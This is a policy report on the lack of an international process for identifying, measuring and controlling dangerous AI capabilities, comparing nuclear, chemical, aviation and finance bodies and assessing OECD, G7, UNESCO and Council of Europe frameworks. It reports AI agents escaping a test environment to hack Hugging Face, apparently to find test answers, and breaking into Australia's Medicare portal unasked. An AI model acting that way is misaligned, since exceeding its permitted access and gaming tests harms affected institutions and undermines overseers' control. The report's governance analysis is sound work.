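# The missing international process for identifying, measuring and controlling dangerous AI capabilities

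## Dangerous AI capabilities and why they cross borders

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time, so a frontier model from 2024 is unremarkable today. The *Policy Advisory* of Australia's Protective Security Policy Framework defines frontier models as the most advanced models available. These models write software, answer scientific questions and hold conversations. With tools such as a web browser, they also work as agents, carrying out a task over many steps with little supervision. A small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build them.

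Most of what frontier models can do is useful or harmless. A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause severe harm if a person misuses it or if the model acts outside human control. Governments worry mainly about cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and losing control of the models.

### What makes a capability dangerous

The evidence is most plentiful for cyberattacks. A model that can find and exploit software flaws can do so quickly, and for anyone who has access to it. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* reports that the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cybersecurity agency, called AI the defining force in cyber threats over the past year. The agency issued more than 4,400 warnings in that year, an 80% rise, though the count includes all kinds of potentially malicious activity and AI's share of the increase is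 unclear. In Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, says attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected flaw and now take about ten hours. Defenders also benefit from this ability. In October 2026, researchers used an OpenAI model to find critical flaws in a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, and governments rushed to patch them.

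Lack of expertise is often the main obstacle to making biological or chemical weapons. The fear is that a model could give an untrained person help that otherwise only a specialist could give, including help when something goes wrong. The danger depends on how much further that person gets with the model than with textbooks and a search engine, and nobody can measure this by letting people try to make real weapons.

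Loss of control, which doesn't require malice, means that a model follows a course its operators did not choose and may not be able to stop. In July 2026 an agent driven by OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions and came to believe that it was looking for the answers to the test it was taking, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

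Capability, behaviour and harm are easily confused. A capability is what a model can do under some set of conditions, behaviour is what it does in a particular run, and harm is the resulting damage in the world. A model that can break into networks may refuse every request to do so because its developer trained it to refuse, but anyone who gets around that training can still use the capability. A model can also misbehave badly but do little harm, for example by breaking into a system that holds nothing of value.

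A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, rather than what it usually does. A common form in cybersecurity is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the tester hides information in a simulated network and instructs the model to retrieve it by exploiting weaknesses. These tests carry some risk themselves. OpenAI has described one, run by the evaluation firm Irregular, in which a configuration error gave the models access to the public internet although they had been told in their instructions that they had none.

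A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance by a company or government, that triggers a further duty such as tighter security or a delayed release. Pre-deployment testing is evaluation before a developer releases a model. The term is imperfect because developers run their models internally for some time before anyone outside can use them, and a model connected to the internet can do harm during that period too.

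### The Medicare breach of June 2026

This happened to Australia on 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June, Australian time), when OpenAI was internally evaluating an unreleased model that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models. The model was working as an agent, researching public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline that draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, although nobody had asked it to break into anything.

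The Australian government did not notice the breach, and at first neither did OpenAI. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company reviewed its billions of earlier training and evaluation runs, and by 12 August its security team had written up the Medicare incident. It told no one in Australia for another four weeks. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. On 1 September, during those four weeks, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, in person. The breach did not come up, according to Guardian Australia reporting relayed in Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*.

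On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reported that the message went to an address for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day. They found the message on 11 September and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute, which tests and analyses new models, learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Meanwhile, on 16 September, OpenAI had published a new framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports. These did not include the Medicare case, apparently because the framework puts incidents that affect outsiders on a slower track.

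Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 23 September in New York, where he was attending the UN General Assembly. He said the investigation would also look at why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI apologised five days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

Nobody knew about the breach for roughly the first 55 of the 84 days between the breach and the email, and only OpenAI knew for the remaining 29. The news then took nine more days to move up through the Australian bureaucracy. A legal duty to report would have dealt with the 29-day delay, but not the 55 days before it, because a company can't report a breach it hasn't found. The Australian government was responsible for the last nine days.

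The damage was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, though it had seen aggregate statistics and internal file names. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the breach was not very sophisticated. The case is therefore a rather weak demonstration of dangerous capability, and Hugging Face is a better one. The Medicare case is worth describing in detail because the harm, the knowledge and the legal authority were in three different places. That would probably also have been true if the portal had held something more dangerous.

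### Who had the harm and who had the authority

The harm occurred in Australia, but the country had very little power over the developer. "Currently, we have no federal oversight of AI models," Rebecca Johnson, an evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, said in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). According to Head Topics, the agent had broken no current Australian law, and the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Altman declined to appear at the parliamentary inquiry's hearing and OpenAI sent Kwon. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reported that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that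 they could choose whether to tell a government about such a breach, and that both said they would welcome a law requiring them to do so.

Authority over OpenAI lay in the United States, and above all in California, where the company is headquartered. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report some safety incidents to the state. Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI governance around the world. But Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said even the Hugging Face break-in fell below the law's reporting threshold. If so, the smaller Medicare breach presumably did too, though Pho's reporting covers only Hugging Face.

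California did have the ordinary power of a state over a company on its soil. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI for answers about the security of its models, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. On 16 November he sued, accusing OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta is asking for an injunction and penalties of $2,500 per violation, and lists the Australian websites among the incidents. No court has tested the allegations. Bonta could compel OpenAI to answer, while the Australian prime minister could only complain to Altman. But Bonta acts for Californians, and Australia has no say in what he asks for or whether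 he settles.

Australia's government plans its own AI law in 2027 and a regulator that could fine companies for failing to report incidents quickly or for refusing independent checks of their models. This may go slightly further than the official review, which recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The US government has already objected to Australian rules for American technology companies, and policy experts cited in TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) expect the new rules to add to the strain.

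A single national law also has limited reach. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. In a country without a reporting law, the company can choose what to disclose. National laws are limited against the other dangers too, because a pathogen made with a model's help in one country can spread to others, and people almost anywhere can use a model that its developer has put online.

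This has led to interest in international agreements, which can be soft law or treaties. Soft law consists of agreed international texts, such as principles and codes, that create no legally binding duty. On 21 September, two days before Albanese announced the breach, Australia and more than 20 other countries backed a call by the leaders of Finland and Norway for control of frontier models. A country that signs such a call and then does nothing embarrasses itself but breaks no law. A treaty legally binds the states that join it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, a member that keeps a secret stockpile is in breach, and other members have a legal claim against it.

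Even a treaty normally puts its duties on governments. If a treaty on AI incidents had been in force in June, Australia's claim would have been against the United States, which would have needed domestic law to make OpenAI comply.

### Identifying, measuring, controlling

The Medicare case raises three separate questions, and an institution could answer one of them well while leaving the others untouched.

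In this case, the developer found the danger in its own records, which it was searching only because of an earlier incident. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. An outside body could not easily have found it, because the evidence was in the developer's records. OpenAI has said that it is spending more than $500,000 a day to search around 50 petabytes of its own data for similar cases.

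When someone suspects that a model is dangerous, testers have to establish what it can do by a method that others accept. In June OpenAI did the testing itself, and the breach happened during the test. A rule that brought in outside testers only just before public release could have come too late for this model. Johnson adds that evaluators should look at how an agent pursues its goal as well as whether it succeeds. A test that scored only the answer would have given this agent credit for finding the figures on medical spending.

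Someone must be able to respond to a dangerous capability by requiring a fix, holding back a release or stopping a model from running. OpenAI could do all of these at any time. American authorities could do some of them, slowly and through the courts, while Australia could only patch its website.

The claim that no standing international process identifies, measures or controls dangerous AI capabilities is partly true. A UN scientific panel, a network of national testing institutes and the European Union's AI Office each do some of this work. Whether they amount to an international process depends on what such a process must have, such as a lasting mandate or an agreed response.

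## What counts as an institutionalised international process

International law has no settled definition of an institutionalised process, so a working one has to do. On the definition used here, a process is institutionalised when it meets six conditions:

1. Several states have given it a lasting mandate, which doesn't lapse when a summit ends or a government changes.
2. It has permanent staff and funds.
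3. It has a right of access to the information it needs, which for AI can mean the model itself.
4. Its members have agreed on a method, so that a result from one country means the same thing in another.
5. It has a duty to report its findings to its members, including the unwelcome ones.
6. Its members have agreed in advance on a response for when a finding crosses a threshold.

The conditions apply to the process as a whole, so one body can do the testing and another can make the decisions, as long as the first must report its findings to the second.

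Identifying, measuring and controlling dangerous capabilities all require a mandate and staff. To identify a capability, a body also needs access to developers' records and a duty to pass on what it finds. A rough method is enough at this stage, since the aim is only to notice which models need a closer look. Measuring requires access to the model itself and a much stricter method, especially for elicitation. This means using tools, prompts, extra attempts or further training to get a model to show its full ability in a test. Two institutes that put different effort into elicitation can get very different scores from the same model, and without an agreed method each government can believe whichever score it prefers. Control requires the agreed response. In practice it also requires the other five conditions, because a government is unlikely to halt a valuable model on the strength of a test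 it doesn't trust.

The list leaves out how fast a process works and which states belong to it, though both matter a lot. A group of twenty countries without the United States and China could meet all six conditions and have no right of access to most frontier models. But speed and membership seem better treated as measures of how good a process is than as tests of whether one exists.

### Summits, standards and hotlines

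Much of what is called international AI governance meets only one or two of the conditions. A summit brings leaders together for a few days, and then the host's officials go back to other work. Usually nobody has the job of checking whether the signatories of a summit declaration carried it out. The Beijing-based World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists the results of the AI summits held in Britain, South Korea and France since 2023 and describes them as voluntary.

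A technical network links national agencies that already have their own staff. The main one for AI is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Agencies in a network can develop a shared method, but that doesn't give any of them a right to test a company's model or oblige them to share their findings with the others. A standard is narrower still, because it provides a written method without specifying who will use it.

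A bilateral hotline serves a different purpose, which is to let leaders reach each other quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It doesn't require either side to disclose anything, and no other country takes part.

Any of these can grow into an institutionalised process. The Financial Action Task Force began as a decision at a G7 summit and can now seriously damage a country's banking links.

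### Testing the definition on existing bodies

Six arrangements from other fields show what the conditions look like in practice: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The ratings below are judgement calls, and "partly" covers a wide range.

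| | IAEA | OPCW | BWC | ICAO | FATF | IPCC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rests on a binding treaty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Lasting mandate | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent staff and funds | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Right of access | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agreed method | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to report | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
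| Agreed response | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |

### Nuclear inspections

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which entered into force in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards, which are checks that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. Each country records and declares its nuclear material, and inspectors then compare the records with what is physically there. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites.

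The IAEA Statute, which governments signed in October 1956, covers most of the six conditions in some detail. Staff may not take instructions from any government. Members pay on a scale modelled on UN dues, and a member that falls two years behind normally loses its vote. Where safeguards apply, inspectors have "access at all times to all places and data" they need.

Governments later narrowed that last right. In the early 1960s, many of them were shocked that foreigners would inspect their most advanced research sites, according to Fischer's *History of the IAEA*. When members negotiated the NPT inspection system in 1970 and 1971, the delegations from Euratom, western Europe's nuclear community, got routine inspections limited to agreed points in each plant. A special inspection can go further, but it needs either the country's consent or a decision by the agency's board that the matter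 is urgent.

If inspectors find a breach, they tell the director general, who tells the 35-nation Board of Governors. The board must then report the breach to all members, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted only six cases of non-compliance in the agency's history.

The last step can be slow, as it was with Iran. On 12 June 2025 the board found the country in non-compliance because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States followed. The Statute sets no deadline for reporting non-compliance to the Security Council. The board did not report Iran until 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after its finding, because that took a separate resolution, according to Reuters' *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

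The resolution passed by 23 votes to 3. Two of the three opponents, Russia and China, hold vetoes in the Security Council, so the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes action there as unlikely. After the board's previous referral of Iran, in 2006, the Council ordered the country to halt some nuclear work and then imposed several rounds of sanctions. The members have thus agreed which body receives a referral, but the response depends on politics at the time. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) classes the IAEA as an ambiguous case of enforcement for much the same reason.

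Access has also failed. Rafael Grossi, the director general of the IAEA, told the board in June 2026 that inspectors had not entered the bombed facilities for almost a year and had lost track of the material there. That includes 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). Iran's ambassador says the bombing has made safe access impossible. A right of access is a government's promise to let inspectors in, and inspectors cannot enforce it themselves.

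An "IAEA for AI" that directly copied the NPT's inspection rules would inspect almost every country except those that build frontier models. The NPT requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. The five states it recognises as nuclear powers accept inspections only where they choose to.

### Chemical inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention treats its members more equally because it bans the weapons for all of them. Members declare their relevant chemicals and plants, and OPCW inspectors visit. By early October 2025, inspectors had completed 154 of that year's 200 planned industry inspections, in 37 countries, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). In *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), the Indian delegation to the OPCW pressed for a return to the pre-pandemic number of 241 a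 year.

This isn't expensive by the standards of the AI industry. NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* puts the OPCW's budget at €80.5 million. OpenAI's search of its own records would cost roughly twice that over a year at its current daily rate.

The OPCW's staff can investigate alleged chemical weapons use only if a member asks. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to any site in another member's territory. OPCW staff train for these inspections, but no member has ever demanded one, probably because an accusation that turns up nothing would be embarrassing and invite retaliation. An AI process that relied on governments to accuse each other might also go unused.

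Syria joined the convention in 2013 under heavy pressure and declared a stockpile. By the director-general's account, 12 years of obstruction and deception followed. The inspectors kept reporting that the declaration was inconsistent, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. But the OPCW could only start to establish the full extent of the programme after the Assad government fell in December 2024. In August 2025 its experts visited four more sites that Syria had never declared. The OPCW meets the six conditions about as well as any security body does, yet a determined government still hid part of a weapons programme from it for over a decade. The OPCW's work still had some value, because it never certified that Syria had complied.

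### A binding treaty with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It is as binding as the chemical treaty but created no inspectorate. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that sponsored it, secretly ran a huge weapons programme in breach of it. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted this only in 1992.

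Members tried to fix the problem in 1994 by setting up a group to negotiate a verification protocol with declarations and visits. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would expose biodefence work and commercial secrets without catching cheats, and the talks collapsed. The convention now has a support unit with a handful of staff. The literature review *International AI Institutions* classes this unit as a treaty secretariat with a limited mandate, separate from full international organisations. A member that suspects another of a breach can complain to the Security Council. Russia did so in 2022 over laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council voted down its request for an investigation.

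The American objection deserves some weight. A vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory can look much alike, and a visit that misses a weapons programme can give false comfort. Frontier AI poses the same difficulty, because the same model can find software flaws for a defender or an attacker, and companies guard their methods closely. Whether inspectors could check an AI agreement without learning those secrets is partly a technical question. If they can't and governments sign anyway, the result will be the same as with biological weapons, a strong norm with no way to tell who is keeping to it.

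### Audits of states, and a blacklist with no treaty

ICAO, the UN's civil aviation body, avoids the problem of gaining access to companies by auditing its member states instead. The audits have been compulsory since 1999 and check whether a country's aviation authority has adequate laws, enough trained inspectors and a proper system for licensing airlines. The authority, not ICAO, inspects the airlines. ICAO shares the audit results with all members and publishes the most serious concerns.

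Other countries then decide whether to keep letting that country's airlines in. In June 2015 ICAO publicly flagged Thailand. That December, after its own assessment, the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which barred Thai airlines from starting new American routes. Thailand reorganised its regulator and put its airlines through certification again, and ICAO removed the flag in October 2017. Trager and colleagues propose certifying countries' AI oversight in a similar way. An ICAO-style audit can show that a country supervises its laboratories badly, but it can't show what a particular model can do.

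FATF goes further, despite having a weaker legal basis. The G7 created it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it has no founding treaty. It publishes 40 recommendations, and teams of experts from other members evaluate how well each country follows them. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a public "grey list" while they fix them. For the worst cases, FATF calls on its members to take countermeasures. Its mandate ran for fixed terms until ministers made it open-ended in 2019.

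Listing harms a country because banks everywhere apply extra checks to customers from there, and some stop dealing with them. Pakistan was on the grey list from June 2018 to October 2022 and rewrote a series of laws to get off it. The threat works because FATF's members include most of the world's big financial centres, and few countries can do without access to them.

FATF has two weaknesses that matter for AI. It is much better at getting countries to pass laws than at showing that money laundering has fallen. It is also more lenient with powerful countries, which is a problem because an AI process would have to work on the United States first. In 2016 FATF's evaluators gave the United States the lowest possible rating for transparency about who owns companies, but FATF never put the country on the list.

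FATF and the Biological Weapons Convention show that an international process can work without being legally binding, and that binding members is not enough to make it work. The convention binds its members but gives nobody the means to check on them. FATF's recommendations are not binding under international law, yet governments change their laws to satisfy them. The recommendations take effect through national laws that bind banks, and a non-binding AI process would likewise need national laws that bind developers.

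### Assessment without control

The UN's weather and environment agencies set up the IPCC in 1988 to assess what scientists know about climate change. Its authors, who mostly volunteer their time, review published research. Governments then approve the summary line by line, which is slow but makes the findings hard for them to disown. The IPCC doesn't measure emissions or tell governments what to do about them. *International AI Institutions* quotes its motto as "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive".

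An AI counterpart to the IPCC could help governments agree on which capabilities are dangerous, which is a large part of identifying them. But the IPCC works from open literature, while much of the evidence on frontier models is held by companies. The review also cites a warning that the IPCC followed almost two decades of international climate assessments, and AI has had nothing comparable.

### How long inspections took

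President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency on 8 December 1953. According to Fischer's *Looking back*, the agency carried out its first safeguards inspection in 1962, at NORA, a small research reactor in Norway. It therefore took more than eight years to get from the proposal to a first inspection, and that was at a reactor that posed little risk.

Chemical weapons took far longer. Governments put them on the agenda of the disarmament conference in Geneva on 15 August 1968 and formed a working group in March 1980, according to a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Inspections could not begin until the convention entered into force, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, dates to 29 April 1997. That was more than 28 years after chemical weapons went on the agenda and more than 17 years after the working group was formed.

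Politics caused most of the delay in the nuclear case. The Soviet Union opposed safeguards until June 1963, then switched sides, mainly, according to Fischer, because it feared West Germany's nuclear programme. After that things moved quickly. The 48-country committee that designed the NPT inspection system finished in eight months, partly because experts had spent the late 1960s working out how to account for nuclear material as it moves through a plant. The usefulness of that earlier technical work is a decent argument for developing AI tests now, even while the politics looks hopeless.

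Governments can agree on duties to notify much faster than on inspections. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet government kept quiet for two days. Within five months of the explosion, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents.

OpenAI's leaders suggested an AI counterpart to the IAEA in May 2023. On the nuclear timetable, its first inspection would come around 2032.

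### A dangerous result tonight

Suppose an evaluation team at an American laboratory finishes testing an unreleased model tonight and finds that it breaks into well-defended networks often enough to cross the laboratory's own capability threshold. Nobody has misused the model, and it hasn't escaped. Several hundred employees are already using it to write code.

A government must notify the countries at risk if a reactor accident could spread radiation across a border. The World Internet Conference points to this duty, and to the rules on reporting epidemics to the World Health Organization, as models for AI. But both apply only after something has happened in the world. When a laboratory finds a dangerous capability, there is only a test score, so a law that copied these rules, or covered only incidents like the Medicare breach, could miss the finding completely. The test result itself would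 have to trigger the duty to notify. Notification also carries a risk, because every government notified learns that there is a model worth stealing.

Another question is who may check the company's results. Weak elicitation would make the model look safer than it is, and a flaw in the test network could make it look more dangerous. A foreign expert who gets only the company's summary can't tell whether either has happened. Checking properly means running the model, probably on the company's computers and with the model's safeguards off, and someone would need to have agreed to that beforehand.

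Someone must then decide what to do. The company could delay the release, add safeguards, restrict the model to a few employees or carry on as planned. The US government might step in if it has the legal power and finds out in time. Other governments have a strong interest in the decision, because the model could attack their hospitals and power grids, but they have no obvious part in making it. Referring the matter to the UN Security Council, as the IAEA does, wouldn't help them much, because the United States has a veto there. The same would be true if the laboratory were in China, which also has a veto.

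## The OECD, G20, UNESCO, G7 and Council of Europe frameworks

An American laboratory whose tests revealed a dangerous AI capability could consult five international frameworks on AI. Four are non-binding soft law: the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the G20's version of those principles, a UNESCO recommendation, and a G7 code of conduct. The fifth is a Council of Europe treaty that has not yet entered into force.

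Voluntary texts dominate for understandable reasons. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) points to technology that changes faster than rules can, governments that disagree about the purpose of AI policy, and the difficulty of giving smaller countries a real say. Non-binding texts avoid most of these problems.

### The OECD principles

In May 2019 the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. An expert group of more than 50 people had worked on it over four meetings. The Recommendation contains five principles for anyone who builds or runs AI systems and five recommendations for governments. Much of it concerns growth, rights, transparency and skills.

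The fourth principle comes closest to addressing dangerous capabilities. AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lifecycle, including when people misuse them in foreseeable ways, and should not pose unreasonable risks. In 2024 governments added that, where appropriate, people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways.

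This is sensible advice, but it wouldn't help the laboratory much in deciding whether to release the model, because the principle doesn't define an unreasonable risk or set a capability threshold. Managers could cite it to support either holding the model back or releasing it with extra safeguards.

By Hoxtell's count, the 38 members, ten other countries and the EU have adopted the principles. After five years, and regularly after that, an OECD committee must review how they are working. For its first review, the OECD (2024) asked governments what they saw as the main risks of advanced AI. It concluded that the principles were a useful reference for national policymaking and proposed the revisions that ministers adopted in May 2024.

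The OECD also has permanent staff working on AI and a public database of AI policies, which Hoxtell puts at more than 1,300 entries, most of them non-binding. The number of entries reflects how active governments have been, but it is weak evidence of work on dangerous capabilities, because a country can have a dozen policies listed even if none of its officials has ever tested a model.

The OECD's incident monitor searches news reports for harm that AI systems have caused or could have caused, and sorts the cases by type. In 2025 the OECD added a voluntary common format for governments, with 29 criteria for describing an incident. This helps with spotting trends, but the monitor can't find incidents that journalists don't know about. For example, it had nothing to collect on the Medicare breach until the Australian government disclosed it more than three months later. It also wouldn't pick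 up a test score that a laboratory didn't publish.

### The same principles in the G20

China, India and Russia are not OECD members, but they belong to the G20, whose leaders welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD's text at their Osaka summit in June 2019. The United States and China have therefore both endorsed the same few paragraphs on AI safety. The G20 version lacks the provision on overriding a system that the OECD added later.

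The G20 has no permanent secretariat. Its presidency changes every year, and each host chooses what to work on. Britain, which has its own AI plans, will do so in 2027. The OECD compiled examples of members' AI policies for the G20 in 2020, but members do not have to report whether they follow the principles, so there are hardly any results to count. The G20 text is probably useful mainly because American and Chinese officials can both quote it.

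### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT. According to Hoxtell, it applies to all 194 UNESCO members, the widest membership of the five frameworks. It deals at length with discrimination, gender, culture, the environment and education. On safety, it asks governments and developers to prevent unwanted harms and weaknesses that attackers could exploit. It also opposes handing life-and-death decisions to AI systems and using them for mass surveillance. None of these provisions depends on the capabilities a model shows in testing.

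UNESCO's follow-up is more practical than the OECD's. Members report periodically on what they have done, and a country can ask for a readiness assessment, in which experts complete a long questionnaire about its laws, schools, research, economy and infrastructure. Each assessment ends in a national report with recommendations. Dozens of countries have started or finished an assessment.

UNESCO's assessments are a little like ICAO's aviation audits, except that they are voluntary and focus much less on whether a regulator can do its job. A country can do quite well in one even if nobody there can evaluate a frontier model. For most countries this is reasonable, because they have no frontier developer and need data protection laws and trained officials more urgently. But it means UNESCO has done most of this work far from where companies build frontier models. The United States was not a member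 when UNESCO adopted the Recommendation. It rejoined in 2023, and in 2025 gave notice that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

### The G7 code of conduct

In October 2023, the G7 published a code of conduct for the companies that build the most advanced models. The code came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 started that year under Japan's presidency, and it contains 11 actions. Under the first, developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks before and after release, using both internal and independent external testing. The listed risks include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

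This list covers the laboratory's situation. Another action is for developers to share information about dangerous capabilities with other companies, governments and researchers, "as appropriate". The code does not specify anyone the laboratory must tell, and it contains no capability thresholds.

At first nobody monitored whether companies followed the code. In March 2024 G7 ministers meeting in Trento asked the OECD to find a way to do so, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* opened on 7 February 2025. Organisations fill in a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers online. The first version of the questionnaire, *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, asked how a company classifies risks and how it tests whether a system is fit to leave the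 development stage.

By the end of November 2026 the OECD's public list held 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both years, and the OECD (2025) names Google among those in the first round. Other participants include a Korean preparatory school, which has reported twice, and the Paris public transport operator, which has reported once. Neither Meta nor any Chinese company appears on the list.

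Version 2.0 of the questionnaire came out in May 2026. The OECD (2026) designed it to be simpler, especially for small companies, and to ask different questions of organisations that build models and those that only use them. More than 50 organisations pledged to complete it, but only about 20 of them had a 2026 report on the list by the end of November. The French developer Mistral had pledged but not yet reported. Most of the newcomers in 2026 are not frontier developers, so the framework now covers more of the AI industry but provides little more information about the models that governments worry about.

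### What one company's report reveals

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes how the company rates its models' capabilities by level. A model rated "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" needs them before any further development. The company says it tests for chemical and biological risks, cyberattacks and the ability to act autonomously.

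It also names outside testers, including the American and British government institutes and two independent evaluation groups, METR and Apollo Research. It signed voluntary agreements with the government institutes in August 2024. Before launching its GPT-4o model, OpenAI gave more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries access to early versions. An official in a country that has no contact with OpenAI could use this information to ask the company better questions.

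But OpenAI's answers on risk evaluation contain no test scores. They also don't show how close a model came to "High", how much effort went into eliciting its capabilities, or whether an outside tester disagreed with the company's conclusion. For results, OpenAI refers readers to its system cards, the documents it publishes about its models. It includes outside testers' findings there "where possible and relevant", and OpenAI decides which findings are relevant.

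Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), published the same day, is much less detailed. Nearly all its answers on testing link to a page on Anthropic's own website. The company does publish a good deal there and elsewhere. Its document on voluntary commitments, for example, describes capability thresholds that trigger extra security. But a reader who follows these links finds only what Anthropic had already chosen to publish, in its own format, so the questionnaire has added almost nothing.

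The OECD states on its list that it does not review, screen or verify submissions, and that taking part does not certify that a company complies with the code. One of the questions was whether testing takes place in secure environments. In April 2025 OpenAI answered that it did, with restricted access, logging and monitoring. The Hugging Face break-in began in a closed test environment 15 months later. OpenAI's answer may well have been accurate when the company gave it, but nobody was responsible for checking, either in 2025 or after the break-in.

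The OECD's own analysis has the same limitation. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) is based on submissions from 20 organisations. In announcing the results, the OECD said that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure. That may be true, but the evidence is the developers' descriptions of themselves. In an assessment for the Brookings Institution, Tabassi, Tanner and Wirtschafter (2026) found that the loose format had helped a wide range of organisations take part, but made their reports hard to compare and left it unclear who was supposed to use them.

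### A binding treaty with one ratification

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention is a treaty, so it legally binds the states that join it. They must keep AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, offer remedies to people whose rights AI has violated, and set up independent oversight (Council of Europe, 2024).

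In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories to the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and the EU (Overheid.nl). Only the EU had ratified it. According to the Council of Europe (2026), it did so on 15 May 2026 at a meeting in Chișinău.

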